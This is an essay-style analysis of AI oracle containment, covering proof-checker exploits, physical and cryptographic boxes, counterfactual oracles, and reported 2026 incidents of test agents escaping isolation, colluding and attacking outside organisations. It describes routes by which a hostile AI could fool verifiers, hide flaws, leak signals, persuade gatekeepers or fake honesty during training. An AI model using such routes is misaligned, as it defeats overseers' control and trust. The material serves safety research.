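Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate all mathematical texts faithfully, because resolving an ambiguity can be harder than the halting problem. For example, the phrase "let n be the number of steps that program P takes before it stops" defines a number only if P stops. A halting oracle would settle that case, but they claim that other texts lead to problems arbitrarily far beyond what it can solve. This worst-case claim rules out a translator that is right about every text, but a careful reader can still be right about one statement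 about prime numbers.

### Assumptions that come with the proof

Lean lets people add their own axioms or leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry". Either makes it easy to "prove" something false, but Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For most results the list contains at most three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice.

Even a standard axiom matters if the question is whether a theorem follows from a system without that axiom. Alice's box in Yudkowsky's dialogue requires theorems to follow from ZF, and a Lean proof that used the axiom of choice would not show this.

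The command doesn't report conditions written into the theorem itself. Some results in the lecture notes' project depend on a further condition that nobody on the project has proved. They are valid in the same way as a theorem that begins "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". The project labels them as conditional, but a deceptive AI could leave off the label.

### A fault in the kernel

If the kernel had a fault that let through a proof of 0 = 1, an AI that found the fault could prove any statement, because any statement follows from a contradiction. The users would see the same 1 as for a valid proof.

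The users could test for this by asking the AI to prove 0 = 1, or to prove some conjecture and then its negation. If the box ever returned 1 for 0 = 1, or for both the conjecture and its negation, something would be badly wrong. But this test finds a fault only if the AI reveals it by accident or out of honesty. A hostile AI could submit nothing when asked about 0 = 1 and exploit the fault only on a question it cares about.

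Keeping the kernel small is a better defence, because people can then read all of it. They can also write several kernels independently and accept a proof only if every kernel accepts it. A hostile AI would then need a single proof that exploits a fault in each of them. This seems much harder. It still seems possible, because different programmers can misunderstand the same rule, and all the kernels might run on the same faulty processor.

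### Tests and answer keys

Most software has no formal specification, so people check it by running it on some test inputs. These tests can accept a wrong program that fails only on inputs nobody tried. They can also reject a correct program by requiring something that wasn't part of the task. For example, if the task is to show an error when a file is missing and the test checks for the exact words "File not found", a program that displays "No such file" will fail.

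Researchers found many faults of this second kind in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies used for years to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to the technology site The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The rate may well be lower among the other 362 problems, since OpenAI chose to audit those that models often failed. Before the audit, people reading the scores would have blamed the models for failures that were partly the testers' fault.

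Answer keys have similar flaws. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by experts. A program can compare answers with a stored key. In June 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, released a corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

This weakens one of the simplest ways to test a black box. Leitsch and colleagues would reject a claimed oracle after one wrong answer, but that assumes the testers have the right answer. As the machine gets better, a disagreement is more likely to come from a mistake in the testers' answer key. A machine-checked proof has an advantage because nobody needs to know the answer beforehand.

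### A correct theorem beside an unchecked paper

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a form of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. The claimed answer is that a solution can *blow up*, meaning that it stops being well behaved after a finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find this answer and 17 more to formalise and verify it. OpenAI released a paper in ordinary mathematical English and a Lean proof, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

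Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean proof and found that they don't match. One lemma in the paper concerns how smooth the input to a certain operation must be to guarantee a smooth output. To control the output's derivatives up to order m, the paper's lemma requires control of the input's derivatives up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5. For second derivatives of the output, that means controlling seven derivatives of the input instead of six. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker and doesn't prove the paper's lemma. Elsewhere, the Lean proof establishes a different bound by a different argument.

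In a much smaller example, Bastounis and colleagues wrote a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn their proof into Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, but the proof they had submitted was still wrong.

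An AI formalizing an argument in Lean revises its proof until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in the process checks whether the final proof still follows the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the AI has to abandon it to get a proof accepted.

How much this matters depends on what people want. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the paper and read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. Alice's box destroys the proof anyway. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma in other work can't rely on the Lean proof to show that the lemma is right. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, not that it is wrong.

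The dispute has not gone much further than this. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The ten results from August all had Lean proofs. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once.

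The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was providing Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more, and warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 had a Lean proof and 216 did not.

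The warning was justified within a day, when OpenAI withdrew the first three of the 722 manuscripts it had released, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more to repair proofs and correct claims, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes. Formalisation is good at preventing this kind of error, because a kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign.

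Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That seems right, since every unverified manuscript takes up experts' time, and the model can produce them far faster than experts can read them.

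Even with formal proofs, somebody has to read each of the 156 or so statements and decide whether it matches the claim in the manuscript. This is fairly quick if the statement uses only definitions from Lean's library, which is widely used and had 134,678 definitions in July 2026. If the AI wrote new definitions, people have to read those just as carefully, because a contradictory condition could be hidden in one of them.

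Formalisation also can't make a proof understandable. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not follow the manuscript on one of their favourite problems. At a meeting in London in late October, Buzzard complained that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

By then OpenAI had said that its model had written a 1,147-page proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. That claim is even harder to check, and OpenAI has not released the proof. Five physicists are deciding what to do with it. They would first "like to be convinced that it is correct", and other people cannot check it until the physicists publish it.

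### Whether a safe oracle would be any use

In the Arbital dialogue, Bob calls Alice's box useless because people seldom know exactly which theorem they need. He asks how settling the Riemann hypothesis would save the world. Alice replies that the box could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob accepts that it would put some fields decades ahead. But he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, and he thinks the box would put his own field ahead by a week or a month.

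His reason is that MIRI's researchers spend most of their time working out what the theorems should be. They very rarely have an exact statement that they haven't yet proved, and when they do, this lasts for perhaps a week.

Alice then asks whether the AI could suggest the theorems. For example, it could outline a "tiling agent", an AI design that can safely build successors to itself, and prove something about it. Bob is now very worried. The proof might be valid, but the AI would have written the definitions, and it could include a decision-theory trick that later lets it take over. For example, it might exploit an agent's susceptibility to blackmail. The danger is the same as with the theorem about p = 4, except that here a much more intelligent author would have made the flaw on purpose.

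Bob's argument is strong for research in which nobody yet knows what to ask, but it doesn't apply to every use. For some of the uses Simon Fischer proposed, such as finding security flaws, the question is easy to write. People don't need a new theory to ask whether some input crashes a program, and an answer of 1 would be valuable to anyone who maintains the program. Bob's objection applies much more to Fischer's hope of designing molecular machines, because writing the specification would be the hard part.

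The results of 2026 give Alice some support. People had stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely long before an AI produced a claimed solution. In October OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how much time any program needs to solve the hardest satisfiability problems. If the disproof is right, the single bit "false" would be important news well beyond mathematics. But a programmer who wanted to solve those problems faster would still need the method, which the bit doesn't contain.

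Some evidence also suggests that AI can now do the part that Bob considered hardest. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model had posed them itself, rather than anyone at OpenAI. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI can make up for a shortage of good questions, but only in a way that Bob thought was dangerous. The model would choose the subject, the definitions and the argument, and people would read all of them.

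So the box would be quite useful to mathematicians, as Bob half admitted. His objection still seems right about AI safety, because people could have a long list of solved problems and still not know which theorem would show that an AI is safe. As a partial compromise, people could write 1,000 candidate theorems and let the AI choose one to prove. Its choice would carry only about ten bits of information, whereas a theorem it wrote itself, a few hundred characters long, could carry over a thousand. But people would still have to think of the candidates.

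### Specifications of physical things

An attractive plan is to check designs for physical machines the same way. An untrusted AI would submit designs, each with a proof that it meets a specification, and people would build only those whose proofs passed.

The plan is most convincing for machines that engineers have built to behave like mathematics. The voltages in a computer chip vary continuously, but engineers design the chip so that each one counts as either 0 or 1. A proof about zeros and ones is therefore a good guide to what the chip will do. Chip designers were already using proof assistants before AI could write the proofs. Unlike tests, proofs cover every input. People can also ask for a proof of one narrow property, such as that two sets of traffic lights never show green at the same time, without having to specify everything at once.

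The difficulty increases as the specification describes more of what happens outside the program. Suppose people want an insulin pump that never delivers more than 2 units in an hour. The pump releases insulin in pulses of 0.1 units, so the AI proves that its program never sends more than 20 pulses in an hour. The proof covers only the pulses, so the limit on the dose also depends on how accurately engineers have measured the pump. If a worn valve lets through 0.15 units each time, the patient could receive 3 units in an hour, although the theorem is still true. The proof also doesn't show that 2 units is safe. That dose might be dangerous for someone who hasn't eaten, and only a doctor can say what the limit should be.

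Human engineers face the same limits and still find proofs useful. People can add a safety margin. If the AI had to prove a limit of 10 pulses, each pulse could be twice as large as intended before the pump exceeded 2 units. They can also test a prototype, which might reveal the worn valve.

An untrusted AI makes the problem worse because it chooses which of the many acceptable designs to submit. If the specification doesn't mention heat, a hostile AI could pick a pump that overheats after a year. Even an AI that isn't hostile can submit an unsafe design. If the engineers' equations overestimate the strength of one type of joint, an AI searching for the lightest bridge that satisfies them will tend to use that joint everywhere, because it saves the most weight under those equations. A safety margin helps with errors whose size people can estimate, but it may not be enough when a powerful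 search favors designs that exploit the equations' errors.

For this reason, formal specifications seem well worth using for software, chips and narrow safety limits. They are much less convincing for a new drug or a self-copying molecular machine, because nobody knows how to write the important requirement, that it do no harm, as a formula. Even a perfect proof about the pump can't prevent the AI that designed the pump from affecting the world in some other way, such as through a fault in the computer it runs on.

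## Isolating the machine

Certificates and interactive proofs limit what an AI can do through its answers, but they don't stop it from acting in other ways. Some of their guarantees hold even if the AI isn't isolated. For example, a valid proof is still valid if the AI that wrote it has got onto the internet. But if the AI could alter the checker, users could no longer trust an output of 1. If it could detect the verifier's secret coin tosses, it could convince the verifier that two identical graphs are different. And destroying a proof to block a hidden message is pointless if the AI can send the message another way.

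People need to isolate the machine so that only the checked answer leaves, and so that the AI can affect the checker only by submitting something for it to check.

### The ways out

An AI could get a signal out of its box through a network, through the physical side effects of computing, through the timing of its answers, or through the people who use it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), proposes several physical barriers and a limit on what the AI may output. Together with a deadline like Fischer's, the main measures are these:

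| Way out | Barrier | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No cable or radio link, so people carry data in by hand | The AI can't look anything up |
| Hardware | A Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves) inside a concrete bunker, with no moving parts for the AI to control | The building is expensive and may still leak |
| Timing | Release every answer at a fixed time | An easy question takes as long as a hard one |
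| People | Allow only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" | Users have to ask far more questions |

The companion paper also suggests surrounding the cage with explosives that a human gatekeeper can set off. It recommends crude barriers over sophisticated ones, because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but can't break down a wall if it has no limbs.

Hardware is probably the hardest of these to seal, because every working computer gives off heat and radio waves. In 1943 an engineer at Bell Labs noticed that an American military cipher machine caused spikes on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory, and that the spikes revealed the message, even though the machine used a one-time pad, which is mathematically unbreakable. In *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026), Terrisse warns that even a Faraday cage doesn't reliably stop such leaks, and that researchers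 have confirmed some at distances of up to 87.5 metres.

A boxed machine could escape by persuading someone to release it, since somebody can always open the box. Yudkowsky tested this by playing a boxed AI in text conversations with five volunteers, who would each earn $10 if they refused to release him. He persuaded three of them to let him out. Five volunteers with $10 at stake are weak evidence of how trained staff would respond to a dangerous machine, but a machine more capable than a human might also be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

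Limiting what goes into the box seems less useful than limiting what comes out. The companion paper points out that an AI far better than people at drawing conclusions could learn a great deal from the wording of a question, and its users wouldn't know how much they had revealed.

Every barrier makes the AI less useful. The most secure box would release nothing, which would leave no reason to build the AI. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also proposed yes-or-no answers, and that he thought people should never let an AI out of its box "regardless of circumstances". Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy later examined how various containment methods trade security against usefulness.

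According to the companion paper, an imperfect box is still worth having because it would remove many ways for the AI to escape physically. It adds that groups with very different values could agree on what a good box does, though they would never agree on the goals of an AI that acts on its own.

### What happened to ordinary isolation in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

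METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

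Both findings are relevant to checking an oracle. A proof with several provers is sound only if the provers can't communicate while they are being questioned, and here a large group of agents communicated when they weren't supposed to. The scoring program served the same purpose as a verifier. If an AI's reward depends on a verifier's output, the AI has a reason to study the verifier and perhaps to interfere with it.

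On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that dated back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI both had further incidents in September. An OpenAI agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

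These systems were agents with tools, not boxed oracles, and many were being tested on how well they could hack. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about a machine in a sealed bunker, but much better evidence about the kind of isolation companies actually use, which depends on people setting up software correctly every time. Anthropic's case is the most worrying in this respect, because a configuration mistake can make isolation fail even when the machine isn't superintelligent.

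### Running the AI on scrambled data

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Christiano proposed encrypting the AI itself as a barrier, so that the computer running it would handle only scrambled data.

A computer can sometimes do useful work on numbers it can't read. Suppose someone wants to add two secret numbers, 17 and 30, on another person's computer. Working modulo 101, the owner of the numbers hides 17 by adding a random number, 60, and hides 30 by adding another, 45. The computer receives only the results, 77 and 75, which give it no information about 17 or 30. It adds them and gets 152, which is 51 modulo 101. The owner then subtracts the two random numbers, which total 105, or 4 modulo 101, and gets the right answer, 47.

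*Fully homomorphic encryption* allows multiplication as well as addition on encrypted data. Any computation can be broken down into additions and multiplications of bits, so this is enough to run any program. Craig Gentry found the first such scheme in 2009. The program can be encrypted too, because it is data for an interpreter, the software that carries out its instructions.

Adapted to a boxed oracle, Christiano's scheme works like this:

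1. People encrypt the AI's program, the question and any data it needs, and keep the secret key somewhere else.
2. A computer runs the encrypted AI for a fixed number of steps.
3. The AI writes an answer of fixed length, which is also encrypted.
4. People destroy the AI.
5. The computer runs a checker on the encrypted answer, which produces one encrypted bit.
6. People decrypt that bit. If it is 1, they decrypt the answer. If it is 0, they decrypt nothing else.

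In Christiano's example, the answer is the code of a second AI, and the checker tests whether that AI is "certifiably friendly". If it is, people run the second AI under encryption and decrypt only its output. He noted that the box would also work for any problem with a single answer that a program can check.

The argument that nothing else gets out is by contradiction. Suppose the AI could make the computer overheat, or do anything else that people could detect. Then an observer could distinguish the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program of the same length. But the encryption is secure only if nobody can do this efficiently without the key, so any such effect would mean the encryption had been broken.

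A reader suggested that the AI might signal by pausing and restarting. Christiano replied that an encrypted program can't pause. The computer performs the same operations in the same order whatever the AI is doing, and an observer couldn't tell whether the AI had given up. Another reader wondered whether the AI could look for messages whose encrypted form made a recognisable pattern. Christiano answered that encryption mixes in random numbers that the AI doesn't know, so the AI can't predict the pattern.

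### The cost of encryption

The same property makes the box very slow. A computer normally fetches only the item a program needs from memory, but under encryption it can't identify that item, so it has to process every item it might be. One commenter calculated that a program with 500 megabytes of memory would run at least 500 million times slower. Christiano agreed that ordinary programs would slow down badly, but he expected programs written in a more suitable style to do better. He guessed that the methods of the time and special hardware might give a slowdown of "a couple billion", and he hoped researchers could eventually reduce it to about 100.

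More recently, *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) estimates a slowdown of between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times. An hour of the AI's work would then take between about six weeks and 114 years. According to the same post, multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds, compared with nanoseconds normally. That is a slowdown of billions of times, far outside the post's own range. The range may be based on a computer processing many numbers together, but neither figure is a measurement of an encrypted AI.

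The post's author expects that even several breakthroughs in hardware and algorithms would leave a slowdown of 10 to 100 times, and doubts that any company would accept a tenfold increase in the cost of training. But that argument applies to encrypting all of training. People who only wanted answers from an AI they had already trained could encrypt its computation only while it worked on their question. This would be far cheaper, but it wouldn't protect anyone from what the AI did during training, and OpenAI's September incident happened in a training run.

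### Keys, mistakes and unproven mathematics

Somebody has to hold the secret key, and that person might decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity. Christiano acknowledged this problem and hoped to destroy the original key, keeping a limited one that could decrypt only answers that had passed the check. He thought this was probably impossible on an ordinary computer but might be possible on a quantum computer. The key could also leak as radiation while people were using it.

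*FHE Can't Save Us* raises a political version of the problem, in which whoever holds the key decides whether anyone gets to use a superintelligence. It suggests dividing the key among several countries or institutions and requiring, for example, at least five of seven to agree before anyone can decrypt the result. This would also stop one curious person from reading a rejected answer.

Another commenter thought that the AI could put pressure on people without sending any message, because people might suspect that it had created humanlike minds inside the box that would die when it was switched off. Christiano replied that an AI that could influence people without communicating would be dangerous as soon as its code existed, whether or not anyone ran it in a box.

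The most serious doubt is whether the encryption is secure, which nobody has proved. Gentry's scheme relies on the difficulty of certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Many later schemes rely on the difficulty of a related problem, solving a large set of equations that each contain a small random error. The equations are easy to solve without the errors, but nobody knows a fast way to solve them with the errors. If P equals NP, a fast way exists and every such scheme is insecure.

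Several commenters therefore expected a superintelligence to break the code. Christiano replied that he might be wrong about the mathematics or the physics, but that if he was right, no amount of intelligence would help the AI. This is a good reply to the idea that a clever enough AI can defeat anything, but it depends on an assumption about mathematics, and the AI may be much better at mathematics than the people who made it.

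*Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox) discusses one scare, a claimed advance towards a quantum attack that would also have threatened homomorphic encryption. The claim evidently failed, since the title now includes the update "No!". A cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026) argues that this is a good time for AI to improve at breaking codes, because the world is moving to new schemes and public attempts to break them could build confidence in the ones that survive. That seems right for published attacks, but a hostile AI that found a weakness in its own box would have no reason to report it.

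Even a secure scheme can be implemented badly. One critic had more confidence in an ordinary program that denied access, because it would be much easier to check than a cryptographic tool that few people had reviewed. Christiano answered that most failures come from the systems around the cryptography, and that here the surrounding system would be very simple. The incidents of 2026 give both of them some support, since simple restrictions fail when people set them up wrongly, and a more complicated box would need more setup.

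Christiano thought the weak point was the test of the answer, not the quarantine. He later commented that the cryptography still seemed fine but that he no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting.

### Splitting the AI between three computers

Terrisse wanted a box that would hold even against an AI with unlimited computing power. This requires *perfect secrecy*, which means that the encrypted data contains no information about the original. In *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023), Terrisse planned to use Min Liang's scheme, which would make programs at most three times slower but would work only on quantum computers.

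Four months later, Terrisse's *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* reported a flaw in Liang's scheme. The flaw appears with an operation that flips a second bit if the first bit is 1 and otherwise does nothing. The encrypted data changed only when the original data changed, so anyone who watched the encrypted data could work out the first bit. Terrisse's repair covered only a limited set of quantum operations, which is not enough to run every program.

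The 2026 post replaces quantum computers with *secure multi-party computation*, a method from the 1980s that divides each secret between several ordinary computers. Here is how three computers can add two secret numbers, 10 and 20, again modulo 101. The owner hides each number in a straight line with a random slope, so that the line's value at X = 0 is the secret. Each computer gets one other point on each line:

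| | Line | Computer A (X = 1) | Computer B (X = 2) | Computer C (X = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 7X + 10 | 17 | 24 | 31 |
| Second secret | 30X + 20 | 50 | 80 | 110, or 9 |
| Sum | 37X + 30 | 67 | 104, or 3 | 40 |

Each computer adds its own two numbers. Any two of the results are enough to find the line 37X + 30, whose value at X = 0 is the right answer, 30. One computer's numbers alone give no information about the secrets. Computer A has the number 17 for the first secret, and for every possible secret from 0 to 100, exactly one line passes through that secret at X = 0 and 17 at X = 1.

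Multiplication is harder, because multiplying two lines gives a curve. To turn the curve back into a line with the same value at zero, the computers must exchange messages hidden with further random numbers. With both operations, they can run any program.

Terrisse argues that a dangerous program couldn't make any one of these computers misbehave. If it could, somebody watching that computer would learn something about the program, which the method makes impossible. Unlike Christiano's argument, this one assumes nothing about which mathematical problems are hard, but it assumes that no two computers combine their numbers, since any two together could recover everything. With more computers, the method can tolerate more of them leaking to each other.

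In a demonstration, Terrisse ran the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation that can in principle carry out any computation, about three times slower than normal, compared with a slowdown of a thousand times or more. But the demonstration kept all three computers' numbers in one program on one machine, so it lacked the separation that the box needs and the delays that separation would cause.

Terrisse recommends placing the computers at least a kilometre apart, which might still not be enough, and enclosing each in its own Faraday cage. A signal takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre. The computers can prepare the random numbers in advance and do many multiplications at once, but they must wait for a message whenever one multiplication depends on the result of another. A computation with a billion such stages would spend almost an hour waiting for signals to arrive. That delay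 is tolerable, so the method looks much more practical than homomorphic encryption, though the hardware is still the weak point, as it was with the cipher machine in 1943.

### Whether containment is uncomputable

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when doing so would harm people and lets it act otherwise. They argue that such a strategy needs a program, here called Harm, that can determine whether running any given program on any given input would harm anyone.

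They prove that Harm can't exist by reducing the halting problem to it. Take any program T and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T.
2. If T stops, harm people.

The new program harms people if and only if T stops. For example, if T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the new program is harmful only if the conjecture is false. A program that could always tell whether another program is harmful could therefore settle the conjecture. It could also determine whether any other program halts, which no program can do.

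The proof is correct, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title. It shows that no single method can classify every program. People who build a box need to confine only one machine, and they can often settle individual cases. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with five-state Turing machines, about 40 of which were still unclassified when they wrote. The Busy Beaver Challenge classified all of them three years later.

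The definition used by Alfonseca and colleagues also requires the strategy to let every harmless program run. A more cautious strategy would run a program only if given a valid proof that it was harmless. This would block many harmless programs, but it would never allow a harmful one if the proof system and the definition of harm were right. Alfonseca and colleagues correctly conclude that people would at best face a small but positive error rate, but all the errors could be refusals to run harmless programs. Christiano relied on the same idea when he said that his checker would only need to recognise friendly programs written in some special form.

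Alfonseca and colleagues even rely on isolation in their proof. To show that the new program is harmful only if it reaches its second step, they assume that running T can't hurt anyone, because a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. An AI confined as well as T would be harmless for the same reason, and nobody would need to predict what it would compute.

In their example, people could also do without prediction by putting a guard on the second step. The guard would let T run indefinitely and block the harmful operation if the program ever reached it. This would work for every T without solving the halting problem.

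Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricting the programs or their inputs would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, because it would need information about the whole world. This is a reasonable objection to confining an AI meant to manage an epidemic, but a weak one to confining a box that receives a mathematical statement and returns one bit.

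Their result is more damaging to a plan to inspect any AI, however it was built, and release it if it is safe. It also leaves the guard with the problem of recognizing harm. The harmful operation in the example is clearly labelled, but the only operation to watch in a well-isolated oracle is the release of an answer, and nothing in the answer marks it as harmful.

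## Limiting what an answer or a refusal can do

Even an oracle in a perfect box can affect the world through its answers, and nobody can reliably recognise a harmful answer by reading it. People can still change what the oracle gains from giving one, or reduce the number of answers it can choose from.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worked out a design for each approach in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, which has also appeared as *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*. In their model, the oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list. Most outputs leave it in its box, but at least one, called e, eventually leads people to release it, perhaps because it contains a bribe, a threat or a plan with a hidden flaw. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises its reward always picks e. They assume this worst case because a design that is safe in it should also be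 safe in easier ones.

The first option is to switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer. The oracle would then gain nothing from e, but it would also gain nothing from a true answer.

### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

Their solution is the *counterfactual oracle*. After it answers, a random device determines whether the answer is erased. If it is, nobody reads it, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If it isn't, people read the answer only after the oracle has received a reward of zero and shut down.

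The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the quantity it has to forecast, and I is 1 if erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the oracle gets the highest average score by reporting the true expected value of F.

Suppose the device erases 1 answer in 100, and S is 100 minus the square of the error. The oracle is asked how much profit a company will make. If nobody reads the forecast, the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8 million. Suppose also that a forecast of 50 million would excite investors so much that they put the oracle in charge of the company.

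| Answer | Average score after erasure | Reward if people read it | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 50 | −1,840 | 0 | −18.4 |

The oracle does best by answering 6. The investors' reaction doesn't affect this, because they react only when the reward is fixed at zero. When the answer is erased, nobody knows it, so the profit can't depend on it. The best answer is therefore always the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast. Making erasure rarer shrinks every expected reward in the same proportion, so the best answer stays the same.

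*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a graph of causes and effects. The oracle has no incentive to change the actual state of the world, because that state does not affect its reward.

The argument assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the random device. In the example, an accurate oracle scores 96 after erasure and zero otherwise, so it would have a reason to cause erasures if it could. Rare erasures also make training slow. If 1 in 100 answers were erased, people would have to ask about 50,000 questions to get 500 scored answers.

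### Scoring the answer and training the oracle

The answers people read are only as good as the scoring of the answers that are erased unread. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must be willing to test it without the oracle's advice whenever the answer is erased.

Questions with less precise answers need a more complicated scorer. In a 2019 forum thread called *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. One entrant suggested having the oracle predict the best future posts on an AI safety forum, while another AI measured how closely the predictions resembled the real posts. The entrant acknowledged that the oracle might write text that attacked the scoring AI, in which case people would need a simpler measure. Such an attack would be much harder if the oracle could answer only with a single number, such as a company's profit.

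Training may not produce an oracle that aims for a high score, even if the scorer is perfect. In the discussion *Oracle paper*, a critic imagined an oracle that answered every question with an escape message, since somebody would eventually read one. Armstrong replied that the reward covers only a single episode, which ends before anyone reads the answer. The critic asked whether this assumed that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong answered that people provide the reward, so in theory they can define it to cover one episode and train the oracle that way.

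He was right about the reward, but training only selects systems that have scored well. An AI that wanted to be released might forecast accurately throughout training so that people would keep using it, and its scores would match an honest oracle's. An entrant in *Contest* admitted that his proposal had no guarantee against this, although he thought it rewarded the right behaviour.

The reward also doesn't restrict how the oracle finds its answer, so it might take over other computers to forecast more accurately. *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018) suggests building an oracle that is certain its actions affect nothing, including itself. If it accidentally took over a network of computers and useful results appeared in its input, it would look for some other explanation and have no reason to repeat the takeover. SilentCal concedes that this wouldn't work for an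 AI that tries things at random and repeats whatever succeeds. It also seems unwise to rely on a false belief in a machine built to form accurate ones, so people would still need to isolate the oracle physically.

### Several oracles and messages from the future

If the device erases an answer, people still have their question and might ask a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. The first oracle forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. If people would then read a second oracle's answer, the first oracle's forecast would again depend on how readers react to an answer.

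A commenter on *Oracle paper* proposed that each oracle should assume people will ignore all its future answers too. Armstrong objected that this would base every forecast on a very strange world. If each answer has a 1 in 100 chance of being erased, three erasures in a row happen once in a million times, and users who had lost every answer might behave oddly out of frustration. He preferred to make erasure rarer and not let people ask again.

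An accurate oracle can also pass on somebody else's message. In one *Contest* entry, the users promise that if erasure happens, they will spend a week watching the news and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle has to predict that message, so when erasure doesn't happen, the users get advice based on next week's news.

But suppose that, in the world where nobody read the prediction, a hostile AI would take over within the week. The hostile AI would write the message, the honest oracle would predict it correctly, and the oracle's users would read it. If each message could include a prediction of the following week's message, a hostile AI could reach people from much further in the future. Participants worked out that users could break this chain by not consulting any one-week oracle for a week after an erasure, though this wouldn't protect them from a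 hostile AI that appears within the first week.

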